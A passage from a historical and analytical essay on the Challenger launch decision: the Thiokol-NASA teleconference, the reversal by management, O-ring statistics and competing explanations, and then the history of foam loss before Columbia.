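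In the evening's most famous remark, as newspapers quoted it, Mulloy said, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He did not deny using some of those words but said they had been taken out of context. He said his point was that Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that a 53-degree limit might force NASA to wait until April. He could not remember whether he had said it during Thiokol's private discussion or after it. He doubted that it went out over the line, because he had met nobody outside Kennedy who heard it. McDonald, who was in the room with him, recalled that before the break Mulloy had complained about when NASA would ever fly. Houston expected mornings in the fifties to return by Thursday, so the immediate delay might have been only two days.

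Witnesses also disagreed about whether NASA had asked Thiokol to reconsider. At a closed session on February 10, McDonald said that Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data." On February 25 he could no longer say whether NASA had directed the reassessment or Thiokol had volunteered it. Mulloy flatly denied directing it. Lund said that Marshall had rejected Thiokol's reasoning and wanted the company to consider other thoughts, but that he believed Kilminster had asked for time to do so.

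McDonald also unintentionally strengthened the case for launching. Just before the break, he said that the cold was bad for both O-rings but worse for the primary, because the leak check left the secondary already in position to seal. He meant that Thiokol should consider this when setting a minimum temperature. Hardy took it as a reason to launch, and even Boisjoly was briefly confused. Mason later called the remark the main trigger for Thiokol's private discussion.

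### Half an hour off the line

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for a five-minute break, and Thiokol muted its line for about thirty minutes. The group in Utah included about ten engineers and four senior managers. Jerald Mason, who ran all of Thiokol's Utah operations, was the most senior. The other managers were Kilminster, Lund and Calvin Wiggins, the head of the space division. Boisjoly recalled that Mason opened the discussion by saying they had to make a management decision.

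Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table, put a pad of paper in front of them and sketched the joint again. He stopped when he saw that they were not taking in his point. Boisjoly then showed the managers photographs of the blackened grease from 51-C and argued against ignoring physical evidence. A colleague had described only light to dark gray splotches over about 40 degrees of arc on 61-A, the warm flight. Boisjoly also stopped when he could not get anyone to listen.

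The managers thought the primary O-ring could survive some extra blow-by because, in tests, O-rings had sealed with 0.125 inch cut out of them, about three times the erosion on 51-C. If the primary did not seal, they expected the secondary to seal instead. Sally Ride later pointed out to Mason that the secondary ring had not been rated as a reliable backup on the official list of critical items since 1982. He answered that he and his colleagues knew why the rating had changed, and that the secondary still worked in the first moments after ignition. Nobody mentioned the rating during the call or the private discussion.

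Mason then asked Lund to stop judging as an engineer and put on his "management hat." Mason later told the Commission that Thiokol had no data to calculate how slowly a cold ring would move, so the answer required judgment. When Rogers asked whether this was pressure on a subordinate to change his mind, Mason said, "Well, I hope not, but it could be interpreted that way."

Mason polled only Wiggins, Kilminster and Lund, who all agreed to launch. He did not poll the engineers because, he said, he already knew they would not be unanimous. He thought he could judge the views of the quieter ones from long acquaintance, and named William Macbeth and Jack Kapp as supporters of a launch and Russell as neutral. But when Rogers asked whether anyone had said he had changed his mind, Mason replied, "Not per se, no." Boisjoly and Thompson both testified that they had heard no engineer speak in favor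 of launching. Kapp had also countersigned Boisjoly's memo of July 31. Mason may have read some of the silent engineers correctly, but he could have quickly checked by asking them.

The engineers had told NASA not to launch below a certain temperature, but the managers replaced that limit with approval to launch on one particular morning. Arthur Walker, a physicist on the Commission, asked Mason whether the discussion had produced any lower limit. Mason said no, because they had considered only the predicted 29 degrees. No one at Thiokol had said whether an error of several degrees in the forecast would matter.

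Waiting for warmer weather was another option. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, asked why Thiokol couldn't wait a day. Mason said another day would not have given them more information, and Kutyna answered that it would have given them temperature. While the Thiokol group in Utah was off the line, McDonald had suggested to the NASA managers at Kennedy that they launch in the late afternoon, at 48 to 50 degrees. They told him they had already considered and rejected this because of visibility or weather at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

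### The burden of proof

At about nine o'clock Lund recommended against launching, and about two hours later he voted for it. Rogers later asked him how changing hats had changed his mind. Lund said Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that its hardware was ready to fly, but that evening it had found itself trying to prove to Marshall that the hardware was not ready. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He told the Commission that he had not noticed the reversal until several days later and that he should have noticed it sooner.

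McDonald said that at readiness reviews Marshall normally questioned him closely about minor defects, such as a loss of vacuum while a nozzle part was curing, and he had to explain why each was safe. He found this unpleasant but right. Boisjoly was questioned the same way in early 1985, after 51-C, when almost everyone in the room challenged his report on the blackened joints. He doubted that Thiokol could have persuaded NASA to keep flying if he had not seen the joints himself. In January 1986 those joints were his main reason for opposing the launch, and Marshall again demanded numbers he didn't have.

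Mason and Hardy saw nothing unusual in the exchange. Mason said that NASA always tested whatever position a contractor took, and Hardy thought the questions were no sharper than in many earlier discussions. They may well have been right about the tone, since Marshall's managers were used to attacking a contractor's argument until it held up or failed. This practice makes a launch harder to approve when the contractor argues for flying but easier to approve when it argues against, and nobody on the call seems to have allowed for that.

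Feynman showed why the engineers could never have met this demand. Challenger's two boosters had six field joints, and five held. Feynman told Boisjoly that if he had somehow proved that cold O-rings would fail, the flight would have contradicted him at five of the six joints. Boisjoly was arguing that the risk had risen too far, which can be a good reason to wait but cannot prove that a particular joint will leak.

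### The veto Thiokol gave up

Hardy had said that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection, so the company could have repeated its objection after the half-hour break without having to win the technical argument. When Rogers asked Mason whether he had fully realized that he and his colleagues were in effect making the decision to launch, Mason answered, "Yes, sir."

However, the veto belonged to Thiokol, and the engineers had been able to use it only because Lund had adopted their conclusion and Kilminster had refused to go against it. Lund was the only one of the four managers whose job was to speak for engineering. The other three, Wiggins, Kilminster and Mason, were responsible for running Thiokol's shuttle business, whose customer was Marshall. When Mason asked Lund to judge as a manager, the engineers lost their only representative in the vote.

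The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer." Some evidence supports this. Thiokol was negotiating a further contract with Marshall at the time, and McDonald had been in Huntsville for those talks the week before. McDonald also said he had felt pressure from Mulloy's and Hardy's comments. But the testimony does not show that anybody threatened the contract. Mason denied that cost had played a part, said nobody had discussed the schedule during the break, and knew of no private calls from NASA. He admitted that Thiokol took pride in having supported every launch and wanted to keep doing so. Mason could not remember Thiokol ever before advising against a launch that NASA wanted, so its managers had no practice in standing by a refusal.

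### Why nobody spoke up

Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m. Reading from a handwritten page, Kilminster said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that the company recommended launching. Reinartz then asked whether anyone had further comments, according to Mulloy, or whether anyone disagreed, according to Hardy. Nobody answered. Hardy asked Thiokol to put its recommendation in writing, and the call ended at about 11:15.

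Boisjoly was in the room in Utah when Kilminster read the page. He disagreed with parts of it, but he had already made his case twice and believed that managers had the right to decide once they had heard him. He told the Commission that there was no point in doing anything further. To answer Reinartz, he would have had to contradict his superiors in front of their customer, minutes after they had overruled him.

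McDonald was silent for a different reason. He was 2,000 miles away and had assumed that the engineers were using the long break to run new calculations. He noticed nothing new in what Kilminster read, but thought that the people who knew the data best might have reassessed it. When Rogers asked whether he had made his opposition clear before the break, McDonald replied, "Well, I never said I was opposed to the launch."

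The open question to 30 people at three sites was a poor way to find out what the engineers thought. Every line had been muted during the break, so nobody at Marshall or Kennedy knew that Thompson and Boisjoly had argued to the end or that Mason had polled only managers. But Hardy and Mulloy knew that the first recommendation came from engineering, and either could have asked Lund whether his engineers now agreed, or asked Boisjoly by name.

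McDonald also warned Mulloy across the table that he would not sign the recommendation and that it would have to come from Utah. He stressed later that nobody had overruled him and that he had chosen not to sign. Mulloy testified that he knew of nobody asking McDonald to sign, a request that would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all of the readiness papers. McDonald disagreed because, as Thiokol's senior man at Kennedy, he normally gave the company's final approval aloud in the poll the day before launch, and he had never known NASA to ask for a signed statement at this stage.

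While they waited for Kilminster's fax, McDonald objected. He could not understand why NASA would accept a launch below 40 degrees when its own managers believed that 40 was the motor's limit. Mulloy had told him that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the propellant, then about 55. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while the joints froze. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. He added that if he were launch director, he would cancel it for three reasons: the O-rings, the ice on the pad, and the storm driving the booster recovery ships toward shore. The NASA managers told him that these were not his problems, but that they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

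### Why the dispute stopped at Level III

At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich, the program manager at Level II. They told him that the recovery ships were heading into 50-knot winds and would be about 40 miles from where the boosters came down. NASA would probably lose the parachutes and the boosters' nose sections, which McDonald recalled were worth close to a million dollars. They also spoke briefly about ice. Aldrich decided to go ahead. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, although he had just spent more than two hours discussing them.

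McDonald brought in the fax partway through this call and heard the part about the ships. He assumed Mulloy had already covered the O-rings. He told the Commission he had been "absolutely positive" that his concerns would go up the chain, because that was how the system worked.

Mulloy considered the dispute a Level III matter that was already settled. The launch commit criteria, the rules for the countdown, also help explain why he told Aldrich about parachutes but not O-rings. They included an advisory limit on weather in the recovery area and required a discussion when conditions exceeded it. They had no limit for the joints, so they did not require Mulloy to call about them. Thiokol had just proposed such a limit, and he had objected to it as a new launch criterion. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that a minimum of 53 degrees was exactly what he would have expected to find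 in the criteria, and that he would not have launched below it.

Aldrich disagreed that the rules left the matter to Mulloy. He said program requirements clearly called for critical problems to be reported to him and, through him, to headquarters. He could only conclude that Marshall staff had not thought the concern significant enough to report. Kutyna said that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours over whether an airliner's wing was going to fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy replied that he had taken the matter higher by telling Lucas about it in the morning.

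That conversation took place at about 5 a.m. Lucas testified that Reinartz and Mulloy told him some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather, but that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed there was no problem. They showed him Kilminster's fax. He first testified that he had known only that Thiokol had raised a concern, but under further questioning he agreed he had also known that some people there had initially advised against launching below 53 degrees. He spoke to Moore and Aldrich before the launch and did not mention the concern, since Reinartz had told him there was no issue. At about 8 a.m. Lovingood told Jack Lee, Marshall's deputy director, that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. Both of Marshall's top officials now knew about the reversal, but neither was in the chain that approved the launch.

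Rogers asked Lucas whether knowing that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight would have changed his view. Lucas said he was certain it would have. That was easy to say after the accident, and he had not asked how the people who first objected came to agree. But he was also relying on a summary that described the managers' vote as a consensus.

### Rockwell and the ice

Aldrich did hear about the ice on the launch tower, which was a separate problem. To keep the pad's pipes from freezing, workers had left water running slowly through them overnight, which they had never done before. The wind spread the water over the tower, where it froze. A crew inspected the pad between 1:30 and 3 a.m. and found large quantities of ice.

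Engineers at Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, worked on the ice problem in California from early morning. They concluded that falling ice would probably miss the orbiter and land on the launch platform. But they worried that at ignition the exhaust might throw ice from the platform against the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles, or that the boosters might suck ice in. Rockwell had no data from a launch in such conditions.

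At the nine o'clock meeting, NASA's engineers addressed the part of the ice problem they could calculate. Horace Lamberth of Kennedy reported that falling ice would miss the orbiter in the current 10-knot wind and even at 15 knots. Richard Colonna, the orbiter project manager, said that a separate calculation in Houston had given the same result, and that any ice that did reach the orbiter would be light and strike at a shallow angle. They also thought ice rebounding from the platform was not a concern. Both men recommended launching, as did the director of engineering at Johnson.

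Rockwell's managers then said they could not assure NASA it was safe to fly. One of them, Martin Cioffoletti, thought Aldrich had understood that Rockwell was not endorsing the launch. Aldrich recalled hearing that the ice posed a small additional risk that nobody could quantify. Rockwell's vice president of engineering had told Houston that serious damage was probably unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen. Rockwell did not call Aldrich again after the meeting.

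Kutyna pressed Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, on why nobody had simply said go or no-go. Petrone had not been in Florida and could not say whether anyone had asked. Thiokol's engineers had clearly refused and specified a temperature limit, and their managers then had to withdraw that refusal. Rockwell never gave Aldrich a refusal to override. The Commission still found the decision to launch "questionable" given the amount of ice, and noted that the ice had made the crew's emergency escape route dangerous.

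The ice crew also measured the boosters' surface temperatures, which bore on Thiokol's concern. Infrared thermometer readings between 7 and 9 a.m. were about 25 degrees on the left booster and about 8 degrees near the rear of the right one, which later failed. The crew did not report the readings because no launch criterion covered surface temperatures. NASA held the launch for two hours while workers dealt with the ice, and Challenger lifted off at 11:38.

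### Boisjoly, McDonald and Ebeling afterwards

McDonald stood up at the Commission's closed session on February 10 and described the argument over temperature. Four days later the Commission took sworn statements from him, Boisjoly, Thompson and their managers.

That spring Thiokol took McDonald off his job on the booster project and kept Boisjoly away from NASA during the redesign of the joint. In May both men told the Commission they believed this was because of their testimony. The company denied punishing them, but Rogers rebuked it sharply. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts over its treatment of the engineers. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of the redesign and made him a vice president. Shuttles flew again in September 1988 with the new joints.

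Boisjoly went on sick leave from Thiokol in July 1986 and never returned to work there. He sued the company the next year, and a federal court dismissed his claims in 1988. That year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

Ebeling left Thiokol soon after the accident. In a radio interview in January 2016, two months before he died, he said he still blamed himself for not doing more to stop the launch.

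## What the O-ring data showed, and disputed explanations of the decision

Thiokol's engineers based their 53-degree limit mainly on one flight, 51-C, and even that figure was a calculation. Thiokol made it only after finding the damage, according to Boisjoly's account at the Online Ethics Center. The air had been at 18 to 22 degrees several days before that launch and had warmed to 60 to 65 by liftoff.

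Lund described 51-C to investigators more calmly than Boisjoly did. He said that a little puff of gas had got past one ring and the next had stopped it, and he did not consider the erosion critical. He was "concerned with the unknown" because nobody knew how much colder the joint could safely get.

Flight 61-A, which flew in October 1985 with its O-rings at 75 degrees, also had soot behind primary rings. This warm flight with blow-by seemed to cancel the evidence against cold from 51-C, the cold flight with blow-by. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had far more soot and that it was much blacker. He later wrote about the dispute with a philosopher and two former students at the Rochester Institute of Technology. In *Representation and Misrepresentation*, Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) concluded from the two flights that blow-by got worse as the rings got colder and that the primary ring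 could not be trusted even at 75 degrees. Marshall's managers used 61-A only to argue that temperature mattered less, although it also made the joint look worse.

The ground tests were also inconclusive. Thiokol's charts listed four full-size motors it had fired on test stands with O-rings at 47 to 50 degrees, and the rings had held. Robison and colleagues think these firings were harder on the joints than a launch, because a motor strapped down on its side bounces for the full two minutes of the burn. However, *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, notes that engineers had crawled through the test motors after assembly and packed extra putty into the gaps. This closed the holes that let hot gas reach the rings in flight.

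Thompson's bench test of squeezed O-rings, however, showed that cold made the rubber slower to spring back, though not at what temperature a real joint would leak. The test ring had also lost contact at 75 degrees, a temperature at which most flights had come back with clean field joints. Even the page that Kilminster read out in favor of launching stated that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat.

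### Adding the flights without damage

Seven flights before Challenger had heat damage or soot in a field joint. Plotting the number of incidents on only those seven flights against temperature gives a shallow U. Flight 51-C, the coldest, had three incidents, 61-A, the warmest, had two, and the other five had one each. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reproduced this plot in a 1989 paper on the accident. In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints the paper's introduction for statistics students at the University of Waterloo and wonders whether people would have read even this plot correctly if 61-A had had one damaged ring instead of two.

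Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then added the 16 flights with undamaged field joints, all of which had launched at 66 degrees or warmer. All four flights below 65 degrees had suffered damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66 degrees and above. (The boosters from one further flight were lost at sea and could not be inspected.) The undamaged flights show that damage was unusual in warm weather, although they had seemed to contain no information about temperature because nothing had gone wrong on them.

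The same pattern was hard to see in the totals, which looked reassuring. A chart in the hearing record that NASA publishes counts erosion of the primary ring in only 6 of 171 field joints, or 3.5 percent. Four of those six were among the 24 joints on the cold flights, and the other two were among the 114 on the warm flights.

All four cold flights came after NASA raised the leak-check pressure, which engineers suspected of causing damage by itself. But the contrast still holds among the 15 flights after that change, with damage on all four cold flights and two of the eleven warm ones.

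### The regression, step by step

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with a measured quantity, such as temperature. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31 degrees, the forecast temperature they used, and about 2 percent at 60 degrees.

Hoadley also sat on the committee that wrote the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). An appendix to that report, the National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, works through a similar model for the same flights. It treats the six field joints on each flight like six tosses of a biased coin, where the bias depends on temperature and leak-check pressure. It then finds the coefficients that make the observed damage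 most probable. For a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch, the result is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

Here p is the chance that a given primary ring erodes and t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of erosion by about 1.19. Three temperatures give these results:

| Joint temperature | 8.3 − 0.17t | Chance that a given ring erodes | Expected number of eroded rings out of six |
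|---|---|---|---|
| 75°F | −4.45 | 1.2% | 0.07 |
| 53°F | −0.71 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 31°F | 3.03 | 95% | 5.7 |

At 53 degrees the model predicts two eroded rings, the same number 51-C had. Leak-check pressure made no statistically significant difference. The 90 percent interval for the temperature coefficient ran from −0.28 to −0.06, so the data supported an effect of cold but left its size very uncertain. At 31 degrees, 22 degrees below the coldest flight, the interval for the chance of erosion ran from 50 to 100 percent.

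Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle, because gas also had to get past the eroded primary ring and then the secondary ring. Gas had passed an eroded primary ring in about 29 percent of cases, and in two of the seven joints where that happened, heat had reached or eroded the secondary ring. The council's appendix multiplied these rates by the 95 percent chance of erosion, which gives about an 8 percent chance per joint that heat would reach or erode the secondary ring.

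The last step was the chance that an attacked secondary ring would fail, but no flight had tested one to failure. If that chance was one in four, the point estimates give about an 11 percent chance of losing a field joint somewhere on the shuttle, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 12 percent. If the secondary ring always failed once attacked, the figure rises to 39 percent. The committee offered these numbers only to illustrate a method, but they do show that the risk depended heavily on the secondary ring.

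A curve fitted to earlier flights also leaves out anything that had not happened on them. About seven inches of rain had fallen on Challenger during its 35 days on the pad, nearly three times the usual amount. The U.S. House committee that investigated the accident noted that water in the aft joint would have frozen and could have pushed the secondary O-ring out of place.

### Tufte's charge against the engineers

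Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of data, blamed the engineers' charts for the launch. In his book *Visual Explanations*, which Robison and colleagues quote, he called the gap between what the 13 charts had to prove and what they displayed "scandalous". Only one chart had data on both temperature and O-ring damage. The charts omitted the temperatures of 22 of the 24 earlier flights, including all those without damage. The engineers also concentrated on blow-by, which led to the comparison between flights 51-C and 61-A that undid their argument.

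Tufte drew the plot he thought the engineers should have shown, arranging every flight by temperature and scoring each on an index of O-ring damage. Flight 51-C scored 11 and 61-A only 4, because 61-A had soot but no erosion. Tufte wrote that with such a plot, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. The engineers did not know the ring temperatures for most flights, although they had tried to get them, and Tufte's horizontal axis mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures. Robison and colleagues also objected that the vertical axis, an index that added up erosion, heating and soot, did not measure whether a cold ring would seal in time, which was what worried the engineers.

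Boisjoly was defending his own conduct here, and the paper's flight history has at least one mistake: it assigns the 0.171-inch nozzle erosion from 51-B to 61-A. Its point about temperatures is still a good one. In another account at the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled that the engineering groups had less than an hour to prepare their charts. Nobody could have reconstructed the weather and ring temperatures for 22 flights in that time. Tufte's criticism is fairer if it applies to the whole year after 51-C, when Thiokol and Marshall both had reason to suspect cold and neither sorted the flight records by temperature.

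The objection to the vertical axis is weaker, because erosion and blow-by tended to occur together, so a plot of one would have given some indication of the other. In the council's analysis, gas got past 29 percent of the field-joint rings that had eroded and fewer than 2 percent of those that had not.

Still, Tufte was far too confident that a better chart would have stopped the launch. Thiokol's managers had already accepted that the cold might cause some extra erosion and blow-by, so a plot showing more erosion in the cold would have confirmed what they expected. To change their minds, the engineers would have had to show that the primary ring might not seal at all, or that the secondary ring would not seal the joint if the primary failed, and Tufte's plot showed neither.

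### Four explanations and the testimony

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident attributed the launch decision mainly to failed communication. Testimony from Aldrich, Moore and Reinartz about what information did not go above Level III supports this explanation.

Mulloy's testimony about the earlier reviews conflicts with the documents. When Rogers asked him whom he had told about the O-ring concern, Mulloy answered, "Everyone, sir," and said it was in the readiness record. The Commission searched several inches of readiness papers for Challenger's flight and found no mention of the concern. Boisjoly also wrote that in early 1985 NASA's managers had made him soften his view about the cold for the higher review boards.

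Poor communication does not explain Thiokol's reversal, though, because the four Thiokol managers who voted, and Hardy and Mulloy at NASA, had all heard the objection from the engineers themselves and still supported the launch.

In *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that Marshall should have passed the concern upward but rejected poor communication as the underlying problem. It blamed several years of poor technical decisions by top NASA and contractor personnel. The committee found that information about the joint had reached all levels of shuttle management, yet nobody had proposed grounding the fleet. NASA kept flying and planned to fix the joint over 27 months. The committee also accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure for 24 flights a year.

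The managers' reasoning supports the House view. Mulloy used the 1982 rationale for flying with a single effective seal, although Thiokol was arguing that the cold might stop that seal from working. Thiokol's managers then relied on the secondary ring despite its rating. These were mistakes about how the joint worked, and a message to Aldrich would not have corrected them.

But the misjudgment extended below top management. Boisjoly too had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. The committee also said that Marshall's reaction had led Thiokol's managers to discount a proper concern. This fits Lund, who had begun to doubt himself after Hardy's reaction. But Mason said the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him and had probably affected the engineers more.

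Diane Vaughan argues that capable people could make the same mistake for years because they followed the rules of a culture that had gradually come to accept O-ring damage. The House committee also found that the readiness review for Challenger had followed established procedure. Vaughan's theory would predict Mulloy's defense that no launch criterion covered the joints.

Lund's testimony that the burden of proof was reversed that evening is harder to reconcile with Diane Vaughan's view that the managers were following rules. If he was right, they abandoned their usual practice when following it would have delayed a launch. But Mason and Hardy remembered an ordinary argument, and so did Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, who compared it to a Flight Readiness Review. Russell's recollection counts for more than theirs because he had no decision of his own to defend. The House committee also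 thought Reinartz might have violated the readiness review policy by failing to report the call to headquarters. Nor does rule-following explain why Mason polled only managers, since no procedure required it.

*The Challenger Accident* defends Marshall more strongly than Vaughan does. It accuses the Commission and later writers of interpreting events in light of their outcome and dismissing the testimony of Marshall's staff. According to the chapter, those staff had studied and improved the joints and reported their conclusions to their superiors. The chapter argues that they could not have predicted or prevented the accident because they sincerely believed the joints were safe.

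Leon Ray, the Marshall engineer who had called for a redesign since 1977, told the Commission's investigators that communication at the center was very good and that he could pick up the phone and talk to anybody. He had little reason to flatter the managers who had overruled him about the joint. His testimony weakens the idea that people at Marshall could not pass on bad news. However, it concerns the engineers' access to their own managers, while the Commission's complaint was about what those managers told Levels I and II.

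The same chapter contains evidence against its own thesis. Hardy, who had managed the booster project, said afterwards that the motor tests had been too few and too mild to give realistic results. Alex McCool, who had run Marshall's structures and propulsion laboratory, said that no one had taken the problem as seriously as they should have. Their belief in the joint may have been sincere, but it depended on tests that Hardy himself later considered inadequate. Marshall's managers could also have prevented the accident without predicting it, by accepting the booster manufacturer's recommendation to wait for warmer weather.

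Each of these accounts partly explains the conduct of different people. Failed communication best explains why Aldrich and Moore let the countdown continue. The House committee best explains why the joint was still flying in January 1986, and Vaughan and the Marshall historians explain why the people in charge of it did not feel reckless. These accounts do not fully explain Thiokol's reversal. Its managers already believed the joint would tolerate some damage, and Lund said they then let the lack of proof count in favor of the launch.

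### An objection without a number

Boisjoly could not give a number when asked for one, and his exchange with Feynman showed that he could not have proved the joints would fail. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley concluded that only a probability could have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe.

If their estimate of a 13 percent chance of catastrophe was right, Challenger was likely to survive the launch, at least as far as the field joints were concerned. NASA would have learned very little from a safe flight about whether Boisjoly was right, and would probably have taken it as one more reason to distrust the next warning about cold. Managers could still have used the estimate to decide whether a short delay was worthwhile, by comparing the 13 percent risk on a cold morning with 2 percent at 60 degrees.

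Marshall was asking Boisjoly for the kind of estimate that NASA had done little to make possible. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident, and quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

The managers had no figures for O-rings at 29 degrees either, and no flight below 53 degrees to show that the joint would work. Both sides lacked the same data, so how that affected the decision depended entirely on which side had to prove its case.

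NASA could not have stopped a launch for every worry an engineer could not measure, but Boisjoly's was more specific than most. He could explain how cold would delay the seal, he had seen the effect on the coldest previous flight, and he could name the temperature below which no shuttle had launched. A mistake could kill the crew, and waiting for a warmer afternoon would have delayed the launch by a few hours.

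Hardy said after the accident that no one in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours of schedule. By that standard, the engineers only had to show that the cold had raised the risk, and they thought they had. Robison and colleagues add that the boosters would fire below their 40-degree certification limit, and that this alone made an increase in risk hard to deny.

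## Foam loss before Columbia, 1981 to 2002

When NASA designed the shuttle, it required that the vehicle shed nothing that could endanger the crew or delay the orbiter's next flight. A stricter rule barred the external tank's critical zone from shedding any debris except a little insulation that engineers expected to burn away. The orbiter's designers relied on these rules, so they had to make its tiles and carbon wing panels withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot.

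The tank needed foam insulation because it held liquid oxygen at −297 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at −423. Without the foam, ice would have formed on the outside of the tank and broken off at launch, so the foam partly served to protect against debris.

The external tank shed debris on the first flight, in April 1981, despite the rule against it. After Columbia landed, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers said they would have struggled to clear the orbiter for flight if they had known about the "debris shower" in advance. Five years later Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, told the Rogers Commission that foam damage was an example of how well the shuttle program managed risk. Pieces up to a foot long had hit an orbiter, and NASA had worked out with Rockwell what damage would be acceptable.

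### What came off, and how often

The Board had images of the tank from 79 of the 113 flights, and foam loss was visible on 65 of those 79. For most of the others it inferred foam loss from damage to the tiles. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. The Board thought foam caused most of this damage, though ice and launch-pad debris caused some.

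The largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, the wedges of foam where the orbiter's forward struts met the tank. The left ramp lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with usable images, or about 10 percent. The right ramp lost none on 66 flights, perhaps because an oxygen line shielded it from the airflow. Five of the seven known losses were on Columbia, but this is probably because NASA had images of the bipod area from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights and only 14 of Discovery's 30.

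Six of the losses came before Columbia's last mission, STS-107. (Mission numbers did not always follow launch order, and repeated delays meant that STS-107 flew after STS-113.)

| Flight | Launch | Foam missing from the left ramp area | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Declared an in-flight anomaly, then closed it after repairing the tiles |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Edge of a 28-inch divot | Declared an anomaly, blamed trapped gas and made vent holes |
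| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Declared two anomalies and closed them for different reasons |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Missed the loss until 2003 |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Missed the loss until 2003 |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Assigned an "action" with no anomaly |

NASA tried several fixes without establishing why the foam came off. After STS-7, engineers reduced the ramp's angle from 45 degrees to between 22 and 30, based on wind-tunnel tests. NASA added the vent holes on the theory that gas trapped in the foam expanded during the climb and blew pieces off. A physicist on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board tested this theory by forcing dye under pressure into a block of the same foam. He expected an explosion, but the foam cracked and let the pressure out. Investigators also cut open unused ramps and found voids and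 debris inside, probably because workers sprayed the foam by hand. NASA had inspected the ramps only by looking at the outside. The Board concluded that nobody might ever know exactly why Columbia's ramp failed.

The redesign after the Columbia accident did not stop foam loss. On the next shuttle flight, in 2005, a half-kilogram piece of foam came off another part of the tank. Wayne Hale, by then the program manager, admitted that "we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss" (SpaceNews, 2005).

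### Two meanings of an acceptable problem

Until 2002 NASA declared an in-flight anomaly each time it noticed a loss of bipod foam, and it was supposed to close each anomaly before the next launch. After STS-7 the orbiter project reported that it had repaired the tiles, and the next readiness review accepted the repair as a resolution. The review papers did not mention any fix for the foam loss.

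The foam from STS-50 left a gouge 9 inches long and half an inch deep, the largest area of tile damage until then. Two days before the next launch, the Integration Office at Johnson, which handled problems involving more than one part of the shuttle, called the damage an "accepted flight risk." The tank project at Marshall closed its own anomaly report by stating that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue."

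Under NASA's definitions, foam loss could not be both an "accepted risk" and "not a safety-of-flight issue." An accepted risk was a known threat that NASA understood, could not completely eliminate, and thought unlikely to recur. A problem that was not a safety-of-flight issue posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. Someone has to decide whether a flight is worth a risk that could kill the crew, but a harmless problem needs no such decision. Foam loss did not really fit either definition, since NASA did not understand the cause and foam kept coming off.

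NASA could also classify a problem as "in-family," meaning it had seen, analyzed and understood the problem before. Managers could even approve performance outside the limits as in-family if it had happened before, so each foam loss that did no serious harm made the next one easier to accept. In 1993 they closed foam anomalies from STS-56 and STS-58 this way.

By the early 1990s NASA was also calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning it created repair work between flights. At a hearing after the accident, Scott Sparks, a NASA manager for the tank, said most of the pieces were small, according to Fox News' *NASA foam that fell from earlier shuttle not a hazard*. This was true of foam in general, but the worst bipod losses were larger. The original requirement had also ruled out debris that disrupted turnaround, so calling foam a maintenance problem did not make it acceptable under the design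 rules.

### Warnings from other debris

In December 1988, insulation from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis on STS-27R. The crew inspected the damage in orbit with a camera on the robot arm, and their commander, Robert Gibson, later said it looked like a shotgun blast. The orbiter came back with 707 pits and one tile missing. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate over an antenna, and Gibson told the Board that hot air might have burned through without the plate. NASA's investigators recommended better damage records and design changes to eliminate sources of debris. NASA closed the anomaly because it was already changing the nose-cap material.

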